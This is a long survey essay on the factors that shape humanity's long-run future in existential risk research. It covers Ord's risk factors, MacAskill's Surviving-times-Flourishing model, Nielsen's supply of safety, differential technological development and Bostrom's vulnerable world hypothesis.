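# What makes the long-run future turn out well or badly: the factors proposed in work on existential risk

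## The outcomes, and what a mediating factor is

Research on existential risk concerns dangers that could end human history early or permanently ruin its future. Most lists of these dangers include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are given much smaller probabilities. Much of the work is about the dangers themselves. The rest is about how the future will go over thousands or millions of years, and people who accept the same facts about the dangers often disagree about this.

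The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill give similar odds of survival but differ on how good the future is likely to be if we survive. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%. Ord, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), calls himself "really optimistic about the future we could have if only we survive", while MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best futures open to it.

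Strictly speaking, Ord and MacAskill could both be right, since Ord describes the future humanity could have and MacAskill the one we should expect. How far apart those futures are depends on assumptions about what happens between now and then, including whether people notice their mistakes, whether states cooperate, and who ends up in charge. Data on pathogens or warheads can't supply those assumptions.

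Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the book that the podcast discusses, argues that technology has multiplied humanity's power to destroy itself, while humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". Ord uses "wisdom" to mean humanity's ability to make good decisions about its own future, which depends on institutions as well as individual judgment. He thinks wisdom can catch up, and he is open about relying on this assumption more than any other. A reader who accepted all of his risk estimates but doubted this assumption could reach the opposite conclusion about the future.

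### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) specifies *premature* extinction. The added word is necessary because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it comes early.

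Bostrom does not treat the biological species as the thing to protect, because he sees no reason why the boundary of *Homo sapiens* should match what people have reason to value. He thinks a gradual change from humans into something else might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord similarly refers to humanity "or our rightful heirs".

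Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, his term for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it, or because (for instance) a stable world regime blocks further technological change.
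- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them for good.

Ord has a shorter list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. On either list, an existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Even an enormous loss of life does not qualify if humanity can recover from it. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but it was not an existential catastrophe because, as Ord notes, civilisation there did not collapse.

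Bostrom draws the line at permanence rather than at the number of deaths, and he explains why with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the larger difference between the last two, whereas most people see it between the first two. His reason was that only the third outcome removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom's most conservative figure for the loss of those future people is $10^{16}$ lives, based on a billion people at a time living sustainably on Earth for a billion years. From this he draws a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between one OK outcome and another.

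Ord wants humanity to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through the next hundred centuries. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 2,000 centuries, and the chance of lasting that long again would be roughly two in a billion. Security therefore requires a risk that either keeps falling or settles at a far lower level.

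### The paths civilisation could take

Catastrophe and security leave out many possible outcomes. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole future period in which it could continue to exist, and sort trajectories into four families. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays in broadly its present state into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs fundamentally change its course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos.

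The families overlap, and a single history can belong to two or three of them, since a technological breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. The status quo family is also ambiguous. It could mean that the state of civilisation stays constant, that its trends do, or that the rate at which the trends change does. A few centuries of unbroken economic growth would continue a trend but produce a civilisation that nobody today would recognise. Baum and colleagues think that status quo trajectories are unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical processes.

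When Baum and colleagues draw the trajectories as curves over time, they deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled, because the quantity to plot depends on one's ethics. It could be total welfare, average welfare or, for someone who cares most about the worst off, a measure of inequality. If animals count, even today's level is disputed. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion non-human animals for food in 2012, many of them after lives in factory farms, and Baum and colleagues consider it plausible that the world's aggregate value is negative when animals are included. Under an ethics that gives most weight to suffering, a growing population could be bad.

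So some disagreement about the future is disagreement about values. Baum and colleagues also show how much remains once the values are fixed. They take a single ethical theory, time-neutral total utilitarianism, on which all welfare counts equally no matter whose it is or when it occurs, and they find a possible case for five different priorities:

- Reduce the risk of extinction, if extinction is the only thing that could change the long-term trajectory.
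- Reduce the risk of any catastrophe that would permanently end advanced civilisation, if such catastrophes would diminish the trajectory too.
- Speed up technological breakthroughs and make sure they improve welfare, if they can arrive before a catastrophe does.
- Speed up space colonisation on the same condition, if it can come before both a catastrophe and a breakthrough.
- Improve welfare in the near term, if nothing people do now would change the long run.

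Five people with identical ethics could each pick a different item. Baum and colleagues add that earlier work mostly supported one of the first two items, but without the careful empirical study of trajectories that would settle the choice.

### Mediators, moderators and causes

The conditions in that list, such as whether breakthroughs arrive before catastrophes, are examples of mediating factors. The phrase has no settled use in this literature, but it can describe any variable that lies between present conditions and the long-run outcome and whose level makes a good or bad outcome more likely. Statisticians define related terms more strictly, and their definitions are useful.

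If a cold night turns the water on a garden path to ice and a postman slips on it in the morning, the ice is a mediator, because it lies on the causal chain from the cold to the fall. Salting the path would stop the cold from causing falls there. The tread on the postman's boots is a moderator, because the cold doesn't change it, but it affects how often ice leads to a fall. If a dog knocks the postman over, the dog is a direct cause of the fall, which need not involve the ice or the boots.

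The same thing can play several of these roles, as climate change does in Ord's account. He puts the chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand. Most of that figure reflects his doubts about the models, since he knows of no specific mechanism that would do it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he worries more about an indirect route, in which warming strains relations between states and uses up their capacity to solve problems, and so increases the other dangers. Cooperation is the mediator on that route. He also accepts that a hotter world with damaged health systems could be more vulnerable to pandemics. In that case climate change is a moderator, because it changes how much harm a given outbreak does.

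The labels have practical consequences. If climate change does its damage by weakening cooperation between states, anything that keeps states cooperating blocks that damage even while the planet warms, and it helps against every other strain on cooperation too. If climate change instead moderates the risk from pandemics, its importance depends on how dangerous pandemics already are. A claim of mediation also requires separate evidence both that warming weakens cooperation and that weaker cooperation raises the risk.

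### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord uses the terms "risk factor" and "security factor" instead of the causal labels. A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself, and a security factor is anything that lowers that probability. He suggests education as a possible security factor. Mediators, moderators and conditions further back in the causal chain can all be risk factors.

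To compare factors Ord uses an imaginary button. Press it, and the factor is gone for the coming century; the fall in total existential risk is the factor's contribution. Written out for a factor $f$:

$$\text{contribution of } f = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid f \text{ at its present level}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid f \text{ at its minimum})$$

Epidemiologists reason the same way about smoking. They can count deaths from cancer and heart disease, and they can also estimate how much ill health of every kind would be avoided if nobody smoked. A factor can be compared with a direct danger because both are measured in percentage points of total risk. Ord guesses, for example, that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of this century's existential risk, far more than asteroids do.

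The contributions do not have to add up to the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total risk this century is 10%, and consider two factors, hostility between major states and poor surveillance of new diseases. Of the 10 percentage points, 5 depend on neither factor, 2 depend on hostility alone (a war that escalates), and 1 depends on poor surveillance alone (an outbreak that nobody spots). The last 2 depend on both: an outbreak goes unspotted, and then hostile governments withhold what they know about it.

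Removing the hostility lowers risk from 10% to 6%, a contribution of 4 points. Fixing the surveillance alone lowers it to 7%, a contribution of 3. Doing both lowers it to 5%. The separate contributions sum to 7 points, but the joint gain is only 5, because 2 points of the risk arise only when both factors are present and so are counted in both contributions. Ord remarks that once you have eliminated one factor, eliminating the next will no longer do "what it says on the tin". In this example, once the hostility is gone, fixing the surveillance lowers risk by 1 point instead of 3.

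The button shows the size of a factor but not what it would take to change it. Ord calls the whole idea dangerous because nearly every social good is plausibly a security factor, so people may relabel the work they already wanted to do as existential risk reduction. Some factors are so broad that almost everything affects them, and one person's effort barely changes them. The formula also works only if less of a bad factor is always safer, which is false for any variable that is safest at a middling level.

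Ord's measure also records only changes in the probability of catastrophe, and this limit matters more for his disagreement with MacAskill. A factor that halved the value of every future in which humanity survives, but left that probability unchanged, would have a contribution of zero.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's two-factor model has room for such a case. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essay from the research organisation that published it, sets out the derivation. Let a future in which Earth-originating life goes extinct have value 0, and let the best feasible future have value 1. The expected value of the future is then

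$$EV = P(\text{survive}) \times EV(\text{given survival}) + P(\text{not survive}) \times EV(\text{given non-survival})$$

"Not surviving" here means getting locked into a future worth almost nothing, so the second half of the sum is close to zero and drops out. Forethought further assumes that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving in later centuries, which makes that chance a constant that cannot change the ranking of options. What remains is

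$$EV \approx S \times F$$

where $S$ (Surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and $F$ (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future given survival.

In MacAskill's illustration, $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, values he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.1, or 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving futures perfect, without reducing those threats, would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every threat to survival.

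Perfecting the surviving futures gains $S(1-F)$ and securing survival gains $F(1-S)$, so the first gain is larger exactly when $S$ is greater than $F$. Across Forethought's range of estimates, the ratio of the first gain to the second runs from 1.9 (with $S$ at 65% and $F$ at 50%) to 9,801 (99% and 1%). An optimist might keep $S$ at 80% but put $F$ at 90%, thinking that survivors will mostly get things right. Perfecting the surviving futures would then gain 8 points and securing survival 18, so securing survival would take priority. As in the opening puzzle, the optimist and MacAskill would disagree about priorities even though they agree about the danger.

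So far, the argument concerns only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to make progress on, so he claims only that the two are roughly similar in priority. The argument also holds only if $F$ is positive, since raising $S$ would do harm if the average surviving future were worse than nothing.

A mediating factor can act on either term. Better disease surveillance mostly raises $S$. A small group that takes power peacefully and keeps it forever might lower $F$ without changing $S$. The boundary between the terms is partly a matter of definition, though, and the definition can reverse the conclusion. Forethought counts a future as near-worthless only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that nine in ten surviving futures are worth 1% of the best feasible one and the tenth is worth 91%.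 The average is 10%, as in MacAskill's illustration. But a future stuck forever at 1% has lost nearly all of humanity's potential, and on a plain reading of Ord's definition that is an existential catastrophe. If it is counted as one, $S$ drops to 8% and $F$ rises to 91%. Avoiding catastrophe then becomes almost the whole problem, though the possible futures are the same. People who want to reduce existential risk and people who want better futures disagree partly about where to draw this line.

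$S$ also depends on who counts as a survivor. Forethought thinks that if humans alone died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation, which raises its $S$. Ord does not count such a lucky restart as humanity's survival.

Finally, the two terms may be correlated, because the same factor can affect both. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an $F$ of 19%; if badly run, it has a 38% risk and an $F$ of 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and an $F$ of 10%. Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe. Catastrophes are nineteen times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is badly run, and its expected $F$ is 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average. Forethought also describes a case with the opposite effect. If advanced AI needs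 surprisingly little computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but each unit of computing power could also produce more value, so the worlds at greatest risk would also be the most valuable to save. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but concedes that this is debatable.

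## Whether protection keeps pace with destructive power

Ord's claim that humanity's wisdom lags behind its power belongs to an older line of thought, which holds that the long-run outcome depends on whether protection keeps pace with destructive power. As technology advances, people can do more damage, but they can also protect themselves better, with vaccines, building codes and arms treaties, for example. Humanity will probably survive if protection keeps up, but if it falls behind for long enough, some accident or attack will eventually get past it. In MacAskill's terms, this is a view about Surviving, and it leaves open whether the survivors will do anything worthwhile.

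### Running out of room

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, he argued, the industrial revolution had room to spread and so avoided the kind of crisis he now saw coming. Human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, so people mostly used faster machines to do bigger things in the same time, across more territory, rather than the same things in less time. Political units grew to match, and the expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology produced.

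This expansion has to stop when it reaches the size of the Earth, and von Neumann thought it had nearly reached that limit. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be viable military units. Nuclear weapons made matters worse, because a minor invention could now decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

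He thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, so safety would have to come from many small, correct decisions, made day by day or year by year, rather than from a general cure. In his closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, he asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. The most hopeful answer he could give was that humanity had come through similar tests before.

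Von Neumann thought the crisis would probably go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, though he said it would be presumptuous to predict firmly whether war would come. There has been no nuclear war since, but this only weakly supports his hopeful answer. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) counts at least two occasions when one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

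Von Neumann thought humanity was short of room, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* that it lacks wisdom, by which he means the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He thinks the danger grows with the gap between power and wisdom, which implies that slowing the growth of power would help even if wisdom grew no faster. But wisdom is hard to observe, and other things also protect people, such as sprinklers, which make a building safer from fire even if its tenants are careless.

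### Two models that cannot both be the whole story

Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes two simple models of where technology leads, with opposite conclusions.

In his first model, deeper understanding of the world leads to more powerful technologies, which give individuals and small groups more power to do good or harm. Today that power is limited. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 but posed no threat to humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and failed. According to the model, a later group with the same aim would need less skill and money.

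If the trend continues, somebody may eventually discover what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin: a simple, inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether such recipes exist is roughly the question behind Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen doesn't find this very reassuring. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, knew the US Navy's weapons well, and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without the new physics, a bomb that could destroy a city did look impossible. Leahy's mistake isn't evidence that a recipe for ruin exists, but it shows that our not knowing of one is only weak evidence that none does.

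Nielsen's second model is meant to account for a fact that the first doesn't explain. Over the past four centuries, when science and technology did most to increase individual power, violence between people gradually declined and most people's lives became much safer. One common explanation is that norms, empathy and institutions improved faster than weapons did. The key variable in this model is a person's *effective* ability to do harm, meaning the harm they could still do after everyone else has taken precautions. This may have stayed roughly level while raw destructive power rose sharply. Nielsen calls this the "Kumbaya" model, but he doesn't mean to dismiss it. He thinks William the Conqueror and Genghis Khan would have been astonished at how peacefully people live now.

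In January of the same year, Nielsen (2024) wrote in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that he did not know how to reconcile the two. By December he had a variable that could reconcile them, which he calls the supply of safety.

### The supply of safety

The supply of safety is the total protection that a society's institutions and technologies provide, which can be too small for the dangers the society faces. The world looks like the second model when this supply grows as fast as destructive power, and like the first when it doesn't. On this reading, the long decline in violence was an achievement, and nothing guarantees that it will continue.

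The supply of safety is hard to measure, and Nielsen concedes that it has no obvious unit. If the only sign of an adequate supply is that no catastrophe has happened, then saying we survived because the supply was adequate explains nothing. The idea is more useful for comparing dangers, because we can ask why societies protect people well against some of them and badly against others.

Air travel is a case where protection has kept pace. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes within about a year of its introduction in 1952. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. According to Nielsen, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty over the last fifty years. He calls the mechanism a safety loop, in which a product visibly hurts its users and its makers have to fix it or lose their customers.

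The loop works badly when harm is slow to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. It also works badly when everyone bears a little of the harm, as with carbon dioxide. Buyers have no reason to pay extra for a product that is safer for strangers, so companies have little reason to make one. Collective safety is close to what economists call a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and markets supply too little of such goods.

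Refrigerators are an example of both kinds of case. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, and the market worked well in getting manufacturers to switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which refrigerator owners could not have noticed, and scientists took decades to understand the problem. Governments then agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide switch to other chemicals. It helped that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change. Nielsen wonders whether the treaty would have done so well if DuPont had fought it.

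Economists often recommend taxing a harmful product by the cost of the harm, so that the seller takes the harm into account. This requires putting a price on the harm, and Nielsen points out that the Obama administration put the social cost of a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. The harm from basic research is even harder to price, because officials can measure how much carbon a power station emits, but nobody can measure how far a piece of research brings forward a catastrophe that no one has yet imagined.

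### What fire safety shows

Fire is Nielsen's main example of a danger that people control without making its source safe. A match that can light a candle can also light a curtain, so societies have changed what surrounds the match rather than the match itself. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, fire code compliance, and fire detection and response. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* draws a similar lesson from the history of fire, that people had to build safety deliberately, from many layers of partial measures.

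Anyone can start a fire cheaply, including people who want to do harm, yet modern cities rarely burn down. This counts against the common pessimistic view that protection can't keep up when destructive power is widely available. But starting a fire is still far easier than making a city fire-resistant, which took a great deal of money, time and unpopular regulation.

Fire safety also improved only after a great many fires, because engineers learned from burnt buildings, just as aircraft makers learned from the crashes of the Comet airliner. People can't learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, because by definition nobody recovers from it. So fire safety is good evidence that people can protect themselves from a danger they know well and have survived many times, but much weaker evidence that they can do so the first time.

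Nielsen's partial answer is that people sometimes act on a danger before the worst happens, as they did with the Montreal Protocol and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks societies respond better when they expect a threat to be more serious. But they have to agree that the threat is real, and they need time, because institutions are slow to produce treaties and building codes. This is why he worries most about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects it to speed up the discovery of new dangers, and sees no reason to think defences would speed up as much.

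### Why good and bad uses come together

Nielsen argued in February 2026 that scientists can't help protection stay ahead of destructive power by studying only the safe parts of nature, because "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". To benefit from a natural system, people have to learn how to control it, and once they know how to use that control to help, they usually know how to use it to harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how anyone could have had the first two without the third.

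In a footnote he concedes that the dial is only a heuristic and that nuclear weapons don't fit it well, since a chain reaction is a change in kind, not a dial turned too far. He also says it is an empirical question whether deeper understanding does more good than harm in our universe. Doctors and attackers can use the same knowledge without gaining equally from it. It may be easy to turn into a treatment and hard to turn into a weapon, or the reverse. But if the argument is right, we can't make the world safe by choosing harmless sciences. Any choice has to come later, when people turn general understanding into particular tools.

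Even tools for defence can create danger. In 2001, letters containing anthrax were posted to American media and political offices, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a US Army biodefence researcher who, as Nielsen notes, had helped with the investigation.

### Speeding up the right things

People have long tried to favour defence. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities under attack to defend themselves, aiming to make aggressive war impractical.

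Bostrom gave the general strategy its modern name, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that could copy themselves in the wild might end humanity. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended trying to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

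The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom proposed differential technological development as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. He later widened "technology" to include institutional designs and even ideologies, which makes the proposal close to "do helpful things before harmful ones". Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off. He also suspects that public opposition has stopped or delayed some nuclear technology, without an outright ban, by making it too expensive to develop.

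Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued mainly for speeding up protective technologies, rather than slowing down dangerous ones, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls his approach defensive acceleration. It means building things that make defence easier, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, without a central authority that decides which technologies everyone else may have. He thinks places where defence is easy also tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

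Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, addressed slowing development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

### When both sides improve equally

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats a development as neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries get it first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe give a reason to doubt this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). The offence-defence balance is, roughly, how easily an attacker can beat a defender with similar resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how it changes in ground invasions and attacks on software as both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the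 defender when it is high.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen with software. A program has ten security flaws. Attacker and defender search for them separately, and each finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The defender fixes whatever it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

$$P(\text{attacker gets in}) = 1 - \left[1 - p(1-p)\right]^{10}$$

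Even when the attacker and defender are equally good at finding flaws, the attacker's chance of getting in depends on how good they both are. When each finds 1% of the flaws ($p$ = 1%), the attacker gets in about 9% of the time, because it rarely finds any. When each finds half, the attacker gets in 94% of the time. When each finds 99%, the figure falls back to 9%, because the defender has already fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

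A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally can make the world more dangerous for a while and then safer, so its effect depends on how far the contest between them has already gone. The later gain in safety also depends on attackers running out of flaws to exploit. Nielsen worries about what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technologies people had, so more investment in defence would not help much.

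### Distances to a good and a bad outcome

Shovelain and Kristoffersson, of the research group Convergence Analysis, represent the race between protection and destructive power as a graph on which the world is a point. One coordinate is the world's distance from a stably good future, in which society has enough wisdom and coordination to guard against existential risks permanently. (This is close to what Ord calls existential security.) The other is its distance from an existential catastrophe. If either distance reaches zero, the world stays in that outcome. New technology tends to shorten both distances. Because nobody knows exactly where the world is or where it is heading, Shovelain and Kristoffersson model its path as something like a random walk with drift.

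The graph is partly meant to help people find out what they disagree about. Two researchers might agree on what a safety project would achieve, but one thinks catastrophe is close and the other thinks it is far away. The first will expect the project to come too late. The graph lets them see that they disagree only about the starting point.

A reader who commented on Shovelain and Kristoffersson's article used the model to derive a rule for funding research. Suppose the world is 100 steps from the good outcome and 10 steps from the bad one. A project that moves it 5 steps towards the good and 1 towards the bad sounds worthwhile, but ten such projects would use up all 10 steps to catastrophe with 50 steps still to go on the other side. At 20 steps to 1, five projects would reach the good outcome with 5 steps to spare. The break-even point is ten to one. In general, if $G$ and $B$ are the distances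 to the good and bad outcomes, and a project moves the world $g$ and $b$ steps towards them, the project improves the world's relative position only if

$$\frac{g}{b} > \frac{G}{B}$$

The reader suggested funding no project below that ratio. To allow for uncertainty, the rule would also exclude any project with at least a 1% chance of a ten-step jump towards the bad outcome, since there are only ten steps in total.

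The calculation is right that the world's work as a whole has to average better than ten to one for the good outcome to come first, but not every project has to. Suppose everyone else's work moves the world 5 steps towards the good outcome for each step towards the bad. The world then reaches catastrophe when it is still 50 steps short of the good outcome. Adding a project that contributes 6 good steps and 1 bad one would leave it 49 steps short instead. That project fails the ten-to-one test, yet it makes the result slightly better, and if the path is uncertain it also slightly raises the chance of success. A project helps if its ratio is better than that of the work it joins, so the ten-to-one rule is too strict when the world is on course to fail and too lenient when it is comfortably on course to succeed.

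Nobody knows the real distances either, or even what units to measure them in. Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest working hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability, which could give quite different ratios. Dual use matters so much in this model because a project can move the world along both axes at once, as a lot of basic research does if Nielsen is right. If each project moved the world along only one axis, people would simply fund the ones that move it towards the good outcome.

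### Can anyone tell in advance what protects?

All these strategies require somebody to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones before their effects are known. For technologies that exist already this is often easy. Hardly anyone doubts that flame-retardant building materials make people safer. Nielsen lists five harder cases:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is a means of mass killing, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking first.
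- A missile shield looks purely defensive. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed one would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments a way to control them.
- Vaccines protect people, but a country could withhold them from its enemies.
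- Geoengineering might limit climate change, or might disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

The cases aren't equally strong. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. He quotes Bostrom as a critic of geoengineering, but the quoted warning is only about forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, and many supporters of geoengineering would agree with it. The first three cases are more serious because whether the technology is protective depends on who owns it and what they plan to do with it, which an engineer can't determine from the design.

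Judgements about which technologies are protective can date quickly. In 2002, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen suspects that few people today would list work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders how much such lists just reflect the worries of their time. CFCs would once have been listed too, as the safe replacement for ammonia. Von Neumann warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong.

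Nielsen proposes to keep using the idea with caution, re-evaluate each line of work regularly, and get independent opinions from different kinds of people. That seems reasonable for narrow defences against known dangers, where people can check whether the defence works. It helps much less with powerful general-purpose technologies, where a mistake would do the most harm and the evidence may come too late.

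### Does the order matter if everything gets invented?

The order in which technologies are invented can affect the risk of existential catastrophe, even if humanity will eventually invent whatever it can. Suppose a weapon carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until a defence against it exists, and none afterwards. The total chance of catastrophe is about 18% if the weapon comes twenty years before the defence, and zero if the defence comes first.

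Whether a technology is protective at all can depend on the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen points out that an effective missile shield might make long-range missiles not worth building if it comes before many countries have them, but might tempt its owner to attack if it comes after.

If a recipe for ruin is dominant, meaning that no defence against it ever comes, changing the order in which technologies arrive only delays disaster. People would have to avoid ever discovering the recipe, which Nielsen thinks is possible in principle. The number of possible technologies grows exponentially as people combine existing ones, so almost all of them will never exist. He accepts that the simplest and earliest inventions may have been close to inevitable.

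But his argument about dual use makes this less comforting. Most possible technologies will go undiscovered because nobody has a reason to look near them. If dangerous knowledge comes from the same research as useful knowledge, though, people have strong reasons to do that research. Avoiding it would mean giving up some of the benefits, and any one country or company that refused could make the discovery even if all the others held back.

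## Whether the world can coordinate and enforce limits

Holding back from a dangerous discovery works only if everyone does. Some people therefore think the long-run outcome depends mostly on institutions, especially on whether any can stop people and states from using the worst technologies.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

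Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Researchers later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret, and other people would soon have worked it out anyway. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

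The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world with three features:

- Weak preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
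- Weak global governance: states have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Both world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than half that share of the population. But humanity might recover from such an event, so the hypothesis could be true without any threat to the long-run future.

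### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what leads people to do the damage:

- Destruction becomes too easy. This is the case of the glass-and-battery bomb, where a few malicious people are enough.
- A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find, and this gave each a reason not to strike first. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, striking first might have looked like the safe choice.
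- A great many people each gain from doing slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which ordinary driving and farming add up to 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
- A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead because they have misjudged it.

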